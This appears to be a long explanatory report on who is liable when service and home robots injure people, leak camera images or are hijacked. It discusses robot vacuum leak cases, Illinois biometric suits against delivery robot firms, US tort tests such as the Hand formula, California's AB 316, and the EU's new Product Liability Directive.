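Newer security robots may be far more dangerous in a collision. In October 2026, Unitree unveiled the H2-X, a humanoid it says is for security and rescue work. Unitree's video shows the robot kicking in a car door. The day after the unveiling, an H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed flip on stage, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

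The main danger from serving robots may be what they carry. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reports that a young child in a South Korean restaurant suffered second-degree burns after colliding with a robot carrying hot soup. This could have happened even if the robot was moving slowly or standing still. A lid or a deeper tray might have prevented the burns even if the sensors had missed the child, so a claim could succeed without anyone examining the software.

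### Humanoids for the home

The best-known humanoid for household chores is Neo, made by 1X, which began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned its first American deliveries for 2026. Neo weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft covering and tendon-driven joints, which 1X says make it safe around people. The company has said that Neo will not handle anything hot, heavy or sharp. If the software cannot manage a chore, a 1X employee can steer the robot remotely with the owner's agreement, so that employee could be at fault for an injury in the home.

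Other manufacturers promise less. Unitree sells its consumer robots to the public and opened a shop in Beijing in 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* (2026). Its product page for the G1 has told buyers to keep a safe distance from the robot and to understand its limitations before buying. That advice suits a laboratory but is hard to follow in a small flat. A Chengdu company began selling a humanoid called Aiqiu in August 2026 from 98,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to National Business Daily's *会场“搞业务”，赛场跳啦啦操* (2026). The company markets Aiqiu for emotional interaction rather than strength. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects it will take between two and ten years for robots to be able to do most everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place, Sichuan Online's *机器人会上“秀”绝活* (2026) reports.

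Warnings and disclaimers only partly protect a manufacturer. Under the commercial code that nearly all American states have adopted, courts presume that a term excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair. A visiting child has not agreed to any terms. But a clear instruction to keep away lets the manufacturer argue that the owner misused the robot.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a humanoid injuring someone in a private home. This is weak evidence of safety, because so few homes have one. Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and many humanoids go to laboratories, schools and rental firms. Home injuries may also go unrecorded. The shows had audiences with phones, but if a humanoid falls on someone in a kitchen, there may be no video unless the robot's own cameras captured it.

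## Who answers when a robot leaks images or is hijacked?

A robot's cameras can help show how an accident happened, but they also film people in their homes and on the street. Those images can leak, and an outsider who gains control of a robot can use it to spy on or harass people. The best-known cases involve robot vacuums, and journalists brought all of them to public attention.

### Three cases involving vacuums

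In 2020, iRobot collected pictures taken by development versions of its Roomba J7 in the homes of employees and volunteers, to teach its vacuums to recognise objects. According to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that hires people to label training data, and workers in Venezuela then shared some in private Facebook and Discord groups. At least 15 images leaked, including one of a woman on the toilet and one of a child. The number of robots involved is not public.

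MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures. iRobot notified the people whose photos were in the set of 15, but would not say whether it would tell other testers. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, stressed that the images came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. The agreements allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning, but the copies that testers showed the magazine did not state that other people would look at the images. The testers had also signed nondisclosure agreements, which probably kept some from complaining in public. The magazine reported no action by a regulator or court.

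In the Ecovacs case, outsiders took over at least three Deebot X2 vacuums in Minnesota, Texas and California within a week in May 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked to spy on your family* reports that Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, changed his password, but his robot kept shouting racist abuse until he switched it off. There may have been more hijackings, because owners would have had nothing to report if an intruder watched in silence.

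Ecovacs told users that they did not need to "worry excessively", but it had received a warning about its security the year before, according to *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Fell, 2024), an investigation for Australia's public broadcaster. With the owner's consent, Fell's team also took photos through the camera of an Ecovacs X2 without entering the building.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has published an advisory on security flaws in Ecovacs products, *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*. It rates the flaws 8.6 out of 10 for severity and lists the affected software versions. The X2 is not among the listed models. An advisory is only a warning, so it doesn't penalize the manufacturer or compensate owners.

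The third case affected far more robots. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, was trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller when he found that he could access other people's machines. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the flaw exposed camera feeds, microphone audio and maps from nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Some accounts count more than 10,000 devices, including DJI power stations. Both figures count exposed devices, so they don't measure how many households anyone watched.

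DJI wrongly told The Verge that it had resolved the problem, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed a reporter thousands of robots still sending him data, according to the copy of the story in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. DJI then said that its first fix, on 8 February, had not reached every server, and that it had completed a second on 10 February. It attributed nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI left out the exceptions and said it had found no evidence of misuse.

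DJI agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). Owners received an automatic software fix. No lawsuit or regulator's case over the flaw appears to be public. By September, DJI was promoting the privacy of its new models, according to Campbell's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (2026).

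Owners may never hear about a flaw of this kind. The Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with physical hazards, so a leak does not normally lead to a recall. Every American state requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches, but most of these laws cover data such as bank details and identity numbers, and often would not apply when a stranger sees into someone's kitchen.

### Why these claims differ from injury claims

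A person whose picture on the toilet reached Facebook may have no bill to show a court, unlike the woman in the earlier example, who has a hospital bill for her broken wrist. American courts can award money for the distress of having private facts made public, but they have no market price to work from, so two juries could reach very different sums.

A Romo owner is in an even weaker position, because she can't tell whether anyone watched her camera feed. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court held that people whose files the agency had sent to businesses could seek damages in federal court, but those whose files had stayed inside the company could not. A federal judge might treat a camera feed that no one watched like a file that was never sent.

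Leaks also affect many people at once, because a mistake on a manufacturer's server can expose every household it serves. If 7,000 owners each had a loss worth $100, the total would be $700,000, but none of them would hire a lawyer to recover $100. A class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position, makes such a case worth bringing. Some legislatures also set a sum for each violation, known as statutory damages, so that nobody has to prove what a loss of privacy was worth.

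### The Illinois suits against Coco and Serve

Illinois has one of the strongest laws of this type. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and obtain written consent before it collects certain body measurements, including scans of face or hand geometry. The state's supreme court held in 2019 that a person can sue over a violation without showing any further harm.

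On 9 October 2026, two Chicago customers filed proposed class actions under this law in Cook County against the delivery robot companies Coco and Serve. Mitchell Breidinger received a delivery from a Coco robot in September 2025, and Barry Schain received three from Serve robots. According to Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*, they allege that the robots' cameras and lidar measure the faces and hands of customers collecting their orders. The complaints also allege that Coco shares data from its robots with OpenAI for AI training, and that Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies.

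Coco says it has "not collected biometric data in Chicago" and calls the suit frivolous. Serve says it does not use its sensor data to identify individuals and that its systems are not designed to create biometric profiles. Serve's answer depends more than Coco's on how the court reads the statute, because a sensor can measure the shape of a face without anyone using the measurement to identify the person.

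A federal appeals court has accepted a similar argument. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), it held that the Illinois law did not cover measurements Facebook took from photographs of a man who did not use the site, because the measurements could not identify him. Illinois courts do not have to follow that decision, and the plaintiffs have an argument that Zellmer lacked. Tech Times UK's *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands* (2026) reports their claim that the companies may be able to link the measurements to customers' names, addresses and orders. No court had tested the claims when that article appeared on 23 October.

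The complaints also allege that the robots scan people they pass on the pavement. Passers-by have the strongest claim that they never consented, but a robot can't get written consent from everyone on a busy street. If ordinary navigation counts as collecting face geometry, companies could hardly use lidar on Illinois pavements, and a court may hesitate to read a 2008 statute that way. Fixed cameras raise the same issue. Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* describes a proposed class action by Virginia residents who say Google's home cameras store the faceprints of passers-by.

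### An illustrative total

The Illinois statute sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Suppose that 20,000 different customers had collected orders from one company's robots, and that a court found one violation for each customer:

20,000 × $1,000 = $20 million if the company was negligent

20,000 × $5,000 = $100 million if it was reckless

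The number of deliveries no longer matters much. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, which would have tripled these totals if each customer had received three deliveries. The legislature changed the law in August 2024, and a person scanned repeatedly by the same company using the same method can now recover only once for the collection. Schain's three deliveries would probably count as one violation. A customer might still seek a second sum for disclosure of the data, because the statute treats collection and disclosure separately.

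Companies rarely pay the full amount. In 2022 a jury found that the railway BNSF had recklessly violated the law 45,600 times by collecting truck drivers' fingerprints, and the judge set damages at $5,000 per violation, or $228 million. The judge later threw out that sum because a jury should have decided it, and BNSF settled for $75 million. Even a third of the higher total in the robot example would be about $33 million, so a delivery company could owe far more for scanning its customers' hands than for knocking down a customer.

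### What other remedies offer

Most states have no law like this that private citizens can enforce, so people there whose robots leak images have to rely on more general remedies. These remedies differ in who can use them and what a claimant can recover.

| Remedy | Who can use it | What they must show | What it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric privacy statute | The person scanned | Collection or sharing without the required consent | A fixed sum |
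| Consumer protection law | Mainly regulators and state attorneys general | Deceptive or unfair conduct | Court orders, penalties, sometimes refunds |
| Contract or warranty | Usually the buyer or tester | A broken promise | Financial loss, such as part of the price |
| Product liability | Anyone the product injures | A defect that caused physical harm | Compensation for injury and damaged property |

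The closest example of a consumer protection order is the one against Ring, Amazon's home camera company. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Ring had let staff and contractors watch customers' private videos, and that weak security had let hackers harass people through their cameras. The Roomba and Ecovacs cases involved similar problems. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete some of the data. The commission later sent refunds to about 117,000 customers, averaging less than $50 each.

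State attorneys general can bring similar cases. Iowa sued the camera company Lorex in October 2026 for allegedly hiding security risks from buyers, after Nebraska, Texas and Missouri had filed similar suits (Fang, 2026, *Iowa Attorney General Sues Camera Company Over Ties To China*). The same theory could apply to a vacuum manufacturer that advertised secure cameras while it knew of a serious flaw. It would be harder to use against a company that promptly fixed a newly discovered flaw and told its customers.

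The federal government has also restricted sales of some foreign-made robots. In July 2026 the FCC, which authorises wireless devices, acted on a finding that hostile actors could use foreign-made robots to watch Americans or could take control of the machines remotely. New foreign-made models in the covered category generally cannot receive the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. Robot vacuums and mowers are included if they meet the definition, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). But existing models can stay on sale, and the measure does not compensate anyone whose robot has already leaked images. The restriction is also based on where a robot was made, so it would not have stopped an American company's contractor from mishandling pictures.

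The Roomba testers have a stronger contract claim than most people because iRobot had promised them that its suppliers would be "bound by strict confidentiality". One tester, Greg, believes the company broke that promise. But the testers may struggle to recover much, because courts rarely award contract damages for embarrassment. They also had no payment for iRobot to refund, since they had received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for taking part. Buyers can argue that they paid for a better product than they got. Vacuum owners brought a class action in *Khatib v. Ecovacs Robotics, Inc* (2023), but it concerned malfunctions, not hacking.

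Product liability normally requires physical harm, so in the United States it rarely helps someone whose pictures leak. The EU's new rules also cover lost data and some harm from missing security updates. If a hijacker steered a vacuum under someone's feet at the top of a staircase, the injured person could argue that weak security was a design defect. Comparisons between brands would support that argument. In 2025, South Korean government agencies reported camera or photo security flaws in vacuums from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal, while Samsung and LG models scored well.

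### When an outside criminal is the direct cause

Victims could sue the hijacker, but they can seldom find him, and he may have no money. They will usually sue the manufacturer instead, which can argue that a stranger's deliberate crime was the real cause of the harm. American courts often accept this argument when nobody could have expected the crime, but they are less likely to accept it when the risk of that crime was the reason for taking care. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), for example, a federal appeals court held a landlord responsible for an attack on a tenant in a hallway because the landlord knew of earlier crimes there and had let security lapse.

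Security on a camera that moves around the home exists to keep intruders out, so a hijacking is hard to call unforeseeable. The earlier warning to Ecovacs would strengthen a claim if it concerned the weakness the intruders used. Ecovacs could blame owners who reused passwords that had leaked from other websites, but the owners could reply that a leaked password should not have been enough to access the camera. A court that thought both were at fault would usually reduce an owner's compensation, but the owner's fault would be a poor reason to reduce a child's compensation.

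Assigning part of the fault to the criminal can also leave the victim without full compensation. If a jury sets an injured person's loss at $100,000 and assigns 80% of the fault to an unknown hijacker and 20% to the manufacturer, then in a state where each party pays only its own share, the manufacturer owes $20,000 and the victim bears the other $80,000. Other states can make the manufacturer pay the full amount if it had a duty to prevent that specific crime. The manufacturer's insurance may not cover what it owes, because some policies exclude cyberattacks.

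The people directly responsible in the Roomba case worked for a supplier, Scale AI, so a claimant would probably have to show that iRobot was careless in choosing or supervising it. European regulators expect such supervision. Berlin's data protection authority reprimanded a company that had accepted a contractor's promise to delete personal data but had not checked that the data was deleted. Hackers then attacked the contractor, according to *Europe* (2026), a review of data protection cases by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

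European privacy law is also more favourable to victims of hacking. In a 2023 case about an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must prove its security was appropriate, that it does not escape liability merely because criminals broke in, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. A Romo owner in Europe could therefore have a claim without proof that anyone had watched her, although she would have to show that her fear was real, and the award might be small. Regulators can act without proof of harm. France's data protection authority fined a government agency €5 million in January 2026 for weak security after hackers reached jobseekers' data (Gibson Dunn, 2026), but such fines go to the state, not to the jobseekers.

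## Which laws decide who is liable for what a robot does?

European law is also becoming more favourable to people physically injured by robots. By 9 December 2026, EU countries must bring in rules that can make a manufacturer liable for a fault in a software update it sends years after the sale. The United States has no equivalent federal law. American courts mostly apply general rules on negligence and defective products that predate these robots, and some states have added short statutes on delivery robots or AI.

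### Two tests for a bad design

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and in many states the claimant must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

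The consumer expectations test usually costs plaintiffs less to meet, because jurors can rely on their own experience. It suits a claim about a mower whose blades keep turning after someone picks it up. It is less useful when a delivery robot fails to detect a sheet of glass, since few people have a clear idea of how well such a robot should detect glass. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which everyday experience shows how safe a product should be. The test probably won't cover complaints about how a robot's software weighs sensor readings.

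Bystanders can sue over a defective product even though they have no expectations of it as buyers. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect the product and choose another.

The risk-utility test usually requires an engineer to testify that a better design was feasible. A software change, such as a lower speed near corners, may cost almost nothing per robot. That helps the claimant, but she first has to find the relevant setting, and the manufacturer holds the code. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), she only has to show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Texas requires the claimant to prove that a safer alternative existed, so the same claim could be harder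 to win there.

In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a claimant from using a repair made after the accident, such as a remote software update, to prove negligence or a defect. Without that rule, companies might delay fixes until their lawsuits ended. The claimant can still use the update for other purposes, such as showing that a change was feasible if the manufacturer denies it.

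### The Hand formula and a rear sensor

In a negligence case the court considers what the company did, as well as the machine. The best-known way to express the comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

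Suppose that a company's delivery robots sometimes reverse into people, and that a rear sensor would reduce the risk. All the figures here are invented. The sensor costs $150 and lasts three years, so B is $50 per robot per year. Each robot has a 1 in 500 chance of injuring someone this way in a year, and the average loss is $40,000:

P × L = 0.002 × $40,000 = $80

The sensor costs less than the expected harm, so leaving it out looks negligent. No sensor prevents every collision, but if this one prevents three-quarters of them, it saves $60 a year, still more than it costs.

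The operator could reply that the sensor also makes robots stop for no reason. If these stops add $15 a year in late deliveries and remote operators' time, B rises to $65 and the operator is no longer required to fit the sensor. The claimant could then argue that half of all injuries go unreported. If so, the true probability of an injury would be 0.004, and the sensor would save up to $120 a year, or less if the unreported injuries were milder. Poor incident records can therefore change who wins a case.

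The claimant can also propose a different precaution. Programming the robot to turn and look before it reverses might cost only a few dollars a year, so a good lawyer will search for the cheapest change that would have prevented the accident.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually ask juries what a reasonably careful company would have done, partly because nobody can put an accurate price on pain. The formula can also undervalue some people's injuries. If L consists mainly of lost wages, a retired woman's broken wrist counts for less than a surgeon's, although the sensor would protect both equally.

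### Delivery robots as pedestrians

State delivery-robot laws settle some questions of reasonable care in advance by limiting weight and speed. Virginia passed the first in 2017 and initially limited the robots to 50 pounds (23 kilograms) and 10 miles per hour. Washington's 2019 law allowed 120 pounds (54 kilograms) but only 6 miles per hour. At either state's limits, a robot without cargo has about 200 to 230 joules of kinetic energy. Pennsylvania's higher limits allow at least 15 times as much.

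These laws commonly give a robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian but require it to yield to human pedestrians. Many also require brakes, lights at night and a label with the company's name and contact details. An injured person can use the label to find out where to send a claim.

The duty to yield can make a negligence case much simpler. In many states, breaking a safety statute is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. In others, it is only evidence of negligence. Someone hit from behind by a robot, as happened in Philadelphia, could rely on such a duty without arguing about the cost of sensors. An operator who obeys the statute can still be negligent, since a robot within the speed limit may be going too fast for a crowded corner.

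Laws that give robots pedestrian status also affect drivers, who must generally give way to a robot on a crossing as they would to a person and may be at fault if they hit one. But a robot with a pedestrian's duties must also obey the signals. If the Tallinn collision had happened in a state with such a law, the fact that the robot crossed on red would have been strong evidence against the operator.

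Arizona, where one of the more serious alleged injuries occurred, requires an agent who monitors the robot and can take control of it. An injured person there can ask who was monitoring the robot, what that person saw and why they did not intervene. A court might have to decide whether someone who receives alerts from 20 robots is monitoring all of them. If receiving alerts counts as monitoring, an agent who relies on them would not notice an error like the misread signal in Tallinn.

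Some state laws limit the rules cities can add for robots. A city with narrow pavements may therefore be unable to set a lower weight limit, even if the robots obstruct its residents.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

From January 2026, California law stops operators and other defendants from arguing that no person or company is responsible because the AI acted by itself. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI includes systems whose outputs influence physical environments, so it covers robots that infer how to move from what their sensors detect. It may not cover a humanoid that only plays back a recorded dance.

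The ban seems to have been a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no examples of defendants who had used the defence successfully. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

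TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about the AI, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The law in force largely meets that objection by allowing a defendant to raise any other defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and to show that somebody else was at fault.

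If the dancing robot in Cupertino had injured a diner, the restaurant could not have claimed that the robot acted by itself, but it could still have blamed the manufacturer's design. In the Palo Alto collision, Knightscope could still argue that the boy ran into its security robot, because that claim is about what caused the contact.

The exception for foreseeability could allow part of the banned argument. A manufacturer might say that nobody could have predicted what its software would do, which is close to saying that the software acted alone. But courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A delivery robot hitting a pedestrian is easy to foresee, even if no engineer could have predicted the exact error.

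AB 316 also does not make anyone liable. The Senate committee noted that claimants must still prove every element of their case. A person injured by a robot may recover nothing if the operator took reasonable care and the robot's design was not defective.

### The EU's rules, step by step

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes such cases easier to prove, although it also requires a defect. It replaces a directive from 1985. Each EU country must put the new directive's rules into its own law and generally may not make the protection stronger or weaker.

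Suppose a Chinese company begins selling a robot vacuum in Germany in February 2027. Two years later, the company sends an update that makes the vacuum push harder against light obstacles, so that it gets stuck less often. In one flat, the vacuum pushes an electric heater against a curtain and starts a fire.

The directive defines software as a product, so both the machine and the update count as products. If another company wrote the faulty navigation software, the owner can claim against that company too. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's introductory text treats AI developers as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its vacuum is still liable for the vacuum.

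The owner may also be able to sue a company inside the EU. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists, she can claim against the company that stored and shipped the vacuum. A shop becomes liable if it cannot identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same rule covers some online marketplaces. American owners of the INSE stick vacuums could be much less sure of getting help when the sellers did not cooperate.

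She must then show that the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This test is closer to the American consumer expectations test than to the risk-utility test. The court must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to learn after sale, its effects on connected products and its cybersecurity. A better update does not by itself prove that the old software was defective, so manufacturers have less reason to fear that a fix will be used as evidence against them.

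A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The main change for robots is that it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer has this control if it can send updates. The vacuum's maker therefore could not avoid liability by showing that the machine was safe when the owner bought it.

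The fire may have destroyed the vacuum, but the manufacturer should still have its test results and update records. Once the owner has made a plausible case in court, the judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. She must still prove that the vacuum was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but five presumptions can help her.

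| What the owner establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The vacuum broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The vacuum is defective, and this damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

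The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It would probably deny that there was an obvious malfunction, because the vacuum pushed the heater as its software instructed. The owner would then rely on the disclosed tests or on the last presumption. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden, among others, thinks the presumptions effectively reverse the burden of proof. That seems too strong for the last presumption, since the owner must still show that a defect or causal link is likely.

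The manufacturer might also argue that science could not have revealed the defect at the time. This defence would probably fail, because the relevant period includes the years in which the manufacturer controlled the software, and the Tokyo Fire Department had warned in 2019 about vacuums pushing heaters. Finland does not allow the defence at all, but Germany keeps it for most products.

If the fire caused losses of €12,000, the owner could recover part of that sum under the directive:

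| Loss | Amount | Recoverable? |
|---|---:|---|
| Repairs to the flat | €9,000 | Yes |
| Laptop used for work and at home | €800 | Yes |
| Recovering family photos from the laptop | €300 | Yes |
| Camera used only for her business | €1,500 | No |
| The vacuum itself | €400 | No |

She would receive €10,100, or less if the court decided that she was partly at fault for leaving the heater plugged in. She might recover the other €1,900 through a contract, insurance or ordinary negligence law. The directive also covers personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It covers the destruction or corruption of private data but not leaks, so someone whose vacuum exposed her camera feed would still need to claim under privacy law.

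Under the EU directive, manufacturers also cannot reduce what they owe an injured person by blaming a third party. In the earlier example of a hijacked robot, the manufacturer would owe the full sum if weak security made the robot defective and that defect helped cause the injury. In some American states, the victim could be left with 80% of the loss.

Claimants have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. A claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

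### Late countries and old robots

At least four of the 27 EU countries had adopted laws to implement the EU Product Liability Directive by 4 December 2026. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), and the law was published on 27 October. The Netherlands and Slovakia had bills before parliament in August and may have passed them since.

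Others will be late. Januschewsky found that Austria still had a ministry draft but no government bill before parliament. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline. In August, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

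A country's delay in writing a directive into national law matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and someone who loses money because of the delay may be able to sue the state. Both routes are more complicated than suing the manufacturer under a national law that implements the directive.

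National versions will also differ despite the aim of a single standard. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) reports that Sweden and Finland have proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the last presumption, a change that could help claimants with complex technical cases. Denmark plans to keep a separate rule requiring distributors to show that they were not at fault. Reed Smith suggests that courts may have to decide whether some of these differences are lawful.

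Nearly every robot already in a European home will stay under the old rules, because the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. EU product law normally applies that date to each unit rather than to the model, so two identical vacuums could fall under different rules if one reached the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. The directive originally covered products that reached the market "after 9 December", while the old rules covered only those from before that date, so a robot that reached the market on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The EU corrected the error in May 2026.

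The 1985 directive also imposed strict liability for defects, but it left room to dispute whether software was a product, and it excluded the first €500 of property damage. If the update in the example reached a vacuum sold in November 2026, the manufacturer could argue that the machine was safe when it left the factory. Jones Day suggests that a substantial modification or update might bring an older product under the new rules. The case for applying the new rules is strongest when an update changes what a robot does and makes it more dangerous in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, so a routine bug fix probably would not qualify.

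### Operators, machinery rules and Congress

The EU directive applies mainly to manufacturers and sellers. A company that builds delivery robots for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but a restaurant that only rents a serving robot does not. Someone injured by the restaurant's carelessness must rely on national negligence law.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Critics had argued that the proposal would overlap with the new product rules and the AI Act. It did overlap for manufacturers,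 but less so for operators, who can be careless with a robot that has no defect.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, governs the safety of machines before they are sold. It covers autonomous mobile machines and requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. It also requires protection against tampering and records of changes to safety software. Those records could show which version a robot was running when it hurt someone. If a machine does not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent the injury, the claimant can also rely on the directive's presumption of a defect.

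The regulation should cover delivery robots and lawn mowers, but it generally excludes household appliances such as robot vacuums, which are covered by other EU safety laws. Vacuum makers therefore have different duties before the sale, but the same liability rules apply after an accident.

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect some developers from civil suits over AI systems that professionals use, if the developers disclosed how those systems worked. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

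President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered unlawful or too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so AB 316 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

### Would strict liability keep useful robots off the market?

Companies have long argued that strict liability discourages useful products. American makers of light aircraft delivered nearly 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits for much of the decline. Congress then barred most suits over small planes more than 18 years old, and production partly recovered. But the economy, fuel prices and a large stock of used planes also affected sales.

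Medical implants provide better evidence. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), studied a period when injured patients sued large companies that had supplied materials for failed implants. The suppliers had earned little from those sales, and some withdrew from the market. Patenting then fell sharply for new implants compared with other medical devices. A robot company could also lose a supplier if a large sensor or battery maker decided that a small customer was not worth the liability risk.

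Liability can also encourage innovation. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), found that firms facing low or moderate liability costs spent more on research as those costs rose, probably because safer products reduced their liability. When costs were very high, research spending fell as they rose further. The California Senate committee made a simpler version of this argument, writing that the risk of liability encourages companies to act reasonably.

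A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that lawsuits may add little benefit for widely sold products, because buyers avoid dangerous brands, regulators impose safety rules, and legal costs consume much of the money that lawsuits transfer. This argument is somewhat persuasive for robot vacuums, which buyers can compare and a federal agency can recall. It is much weaker for delivery robots, because the people they hit did not choose the brand and no federal safety agency tracks the injuries.

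The rear sensor example gives a rough idea of how much a stricter rule might cost. The sensor prevents three-quarters of the $80 in expected harm, so $20 per robot per year remains. Under negligence law, an operator that fits the sensor and is otherwise careful pays none of this, and the injured people bear it. A rule that made operators pay for every injury, with or without a defect, would move the $20 to the operator. If each robot makes 3,000 deliveries a year, the cost per delivery is:

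$20 / 3,000 ≈ $0.007

A cost of less than a cent per delivery would not keep a useful robot off the streets. The stronger worry is about legal fees and rare, very large awards. A single $5 million award against a company with 1,000 robots would come to $5,000 per robot, which could bankrupt a young, uninsured company.

A stricter rule for robots could also favour more dangerous vehicles. American drivers usually pay for an injury only if they were negligent. If robot operators had to pay for every injury their robots caused, some deliveries might go back to cars even where robots were safer. This is a good argument for treating cars and robots alike, but it does not justify a lighter rule for robots, especially while operators publish too little to show how much safer their robots are.

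The EU's rules do not make companies pay for every injury, and they include some concessions to industry. A small software company can agree with a robot manufacturer that the manufacturer will not reclaim compensation from it. Jones Day reports that Sweden and Germany want to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, partly to preserve incentives to innovate. Businesses have complained more about uncertainty than about strict liability. Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions.

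The directive should eventually produce some evidence on these questions. The Commission must keep a public database of final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts. Private settlements will not appear in it, so many of the smaller claims will be missing. By December 2030, the Commission must also report on the costs and benefits of the new rules and the availability of insurance.

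## What have injured people argued in court, and whom have they sued?

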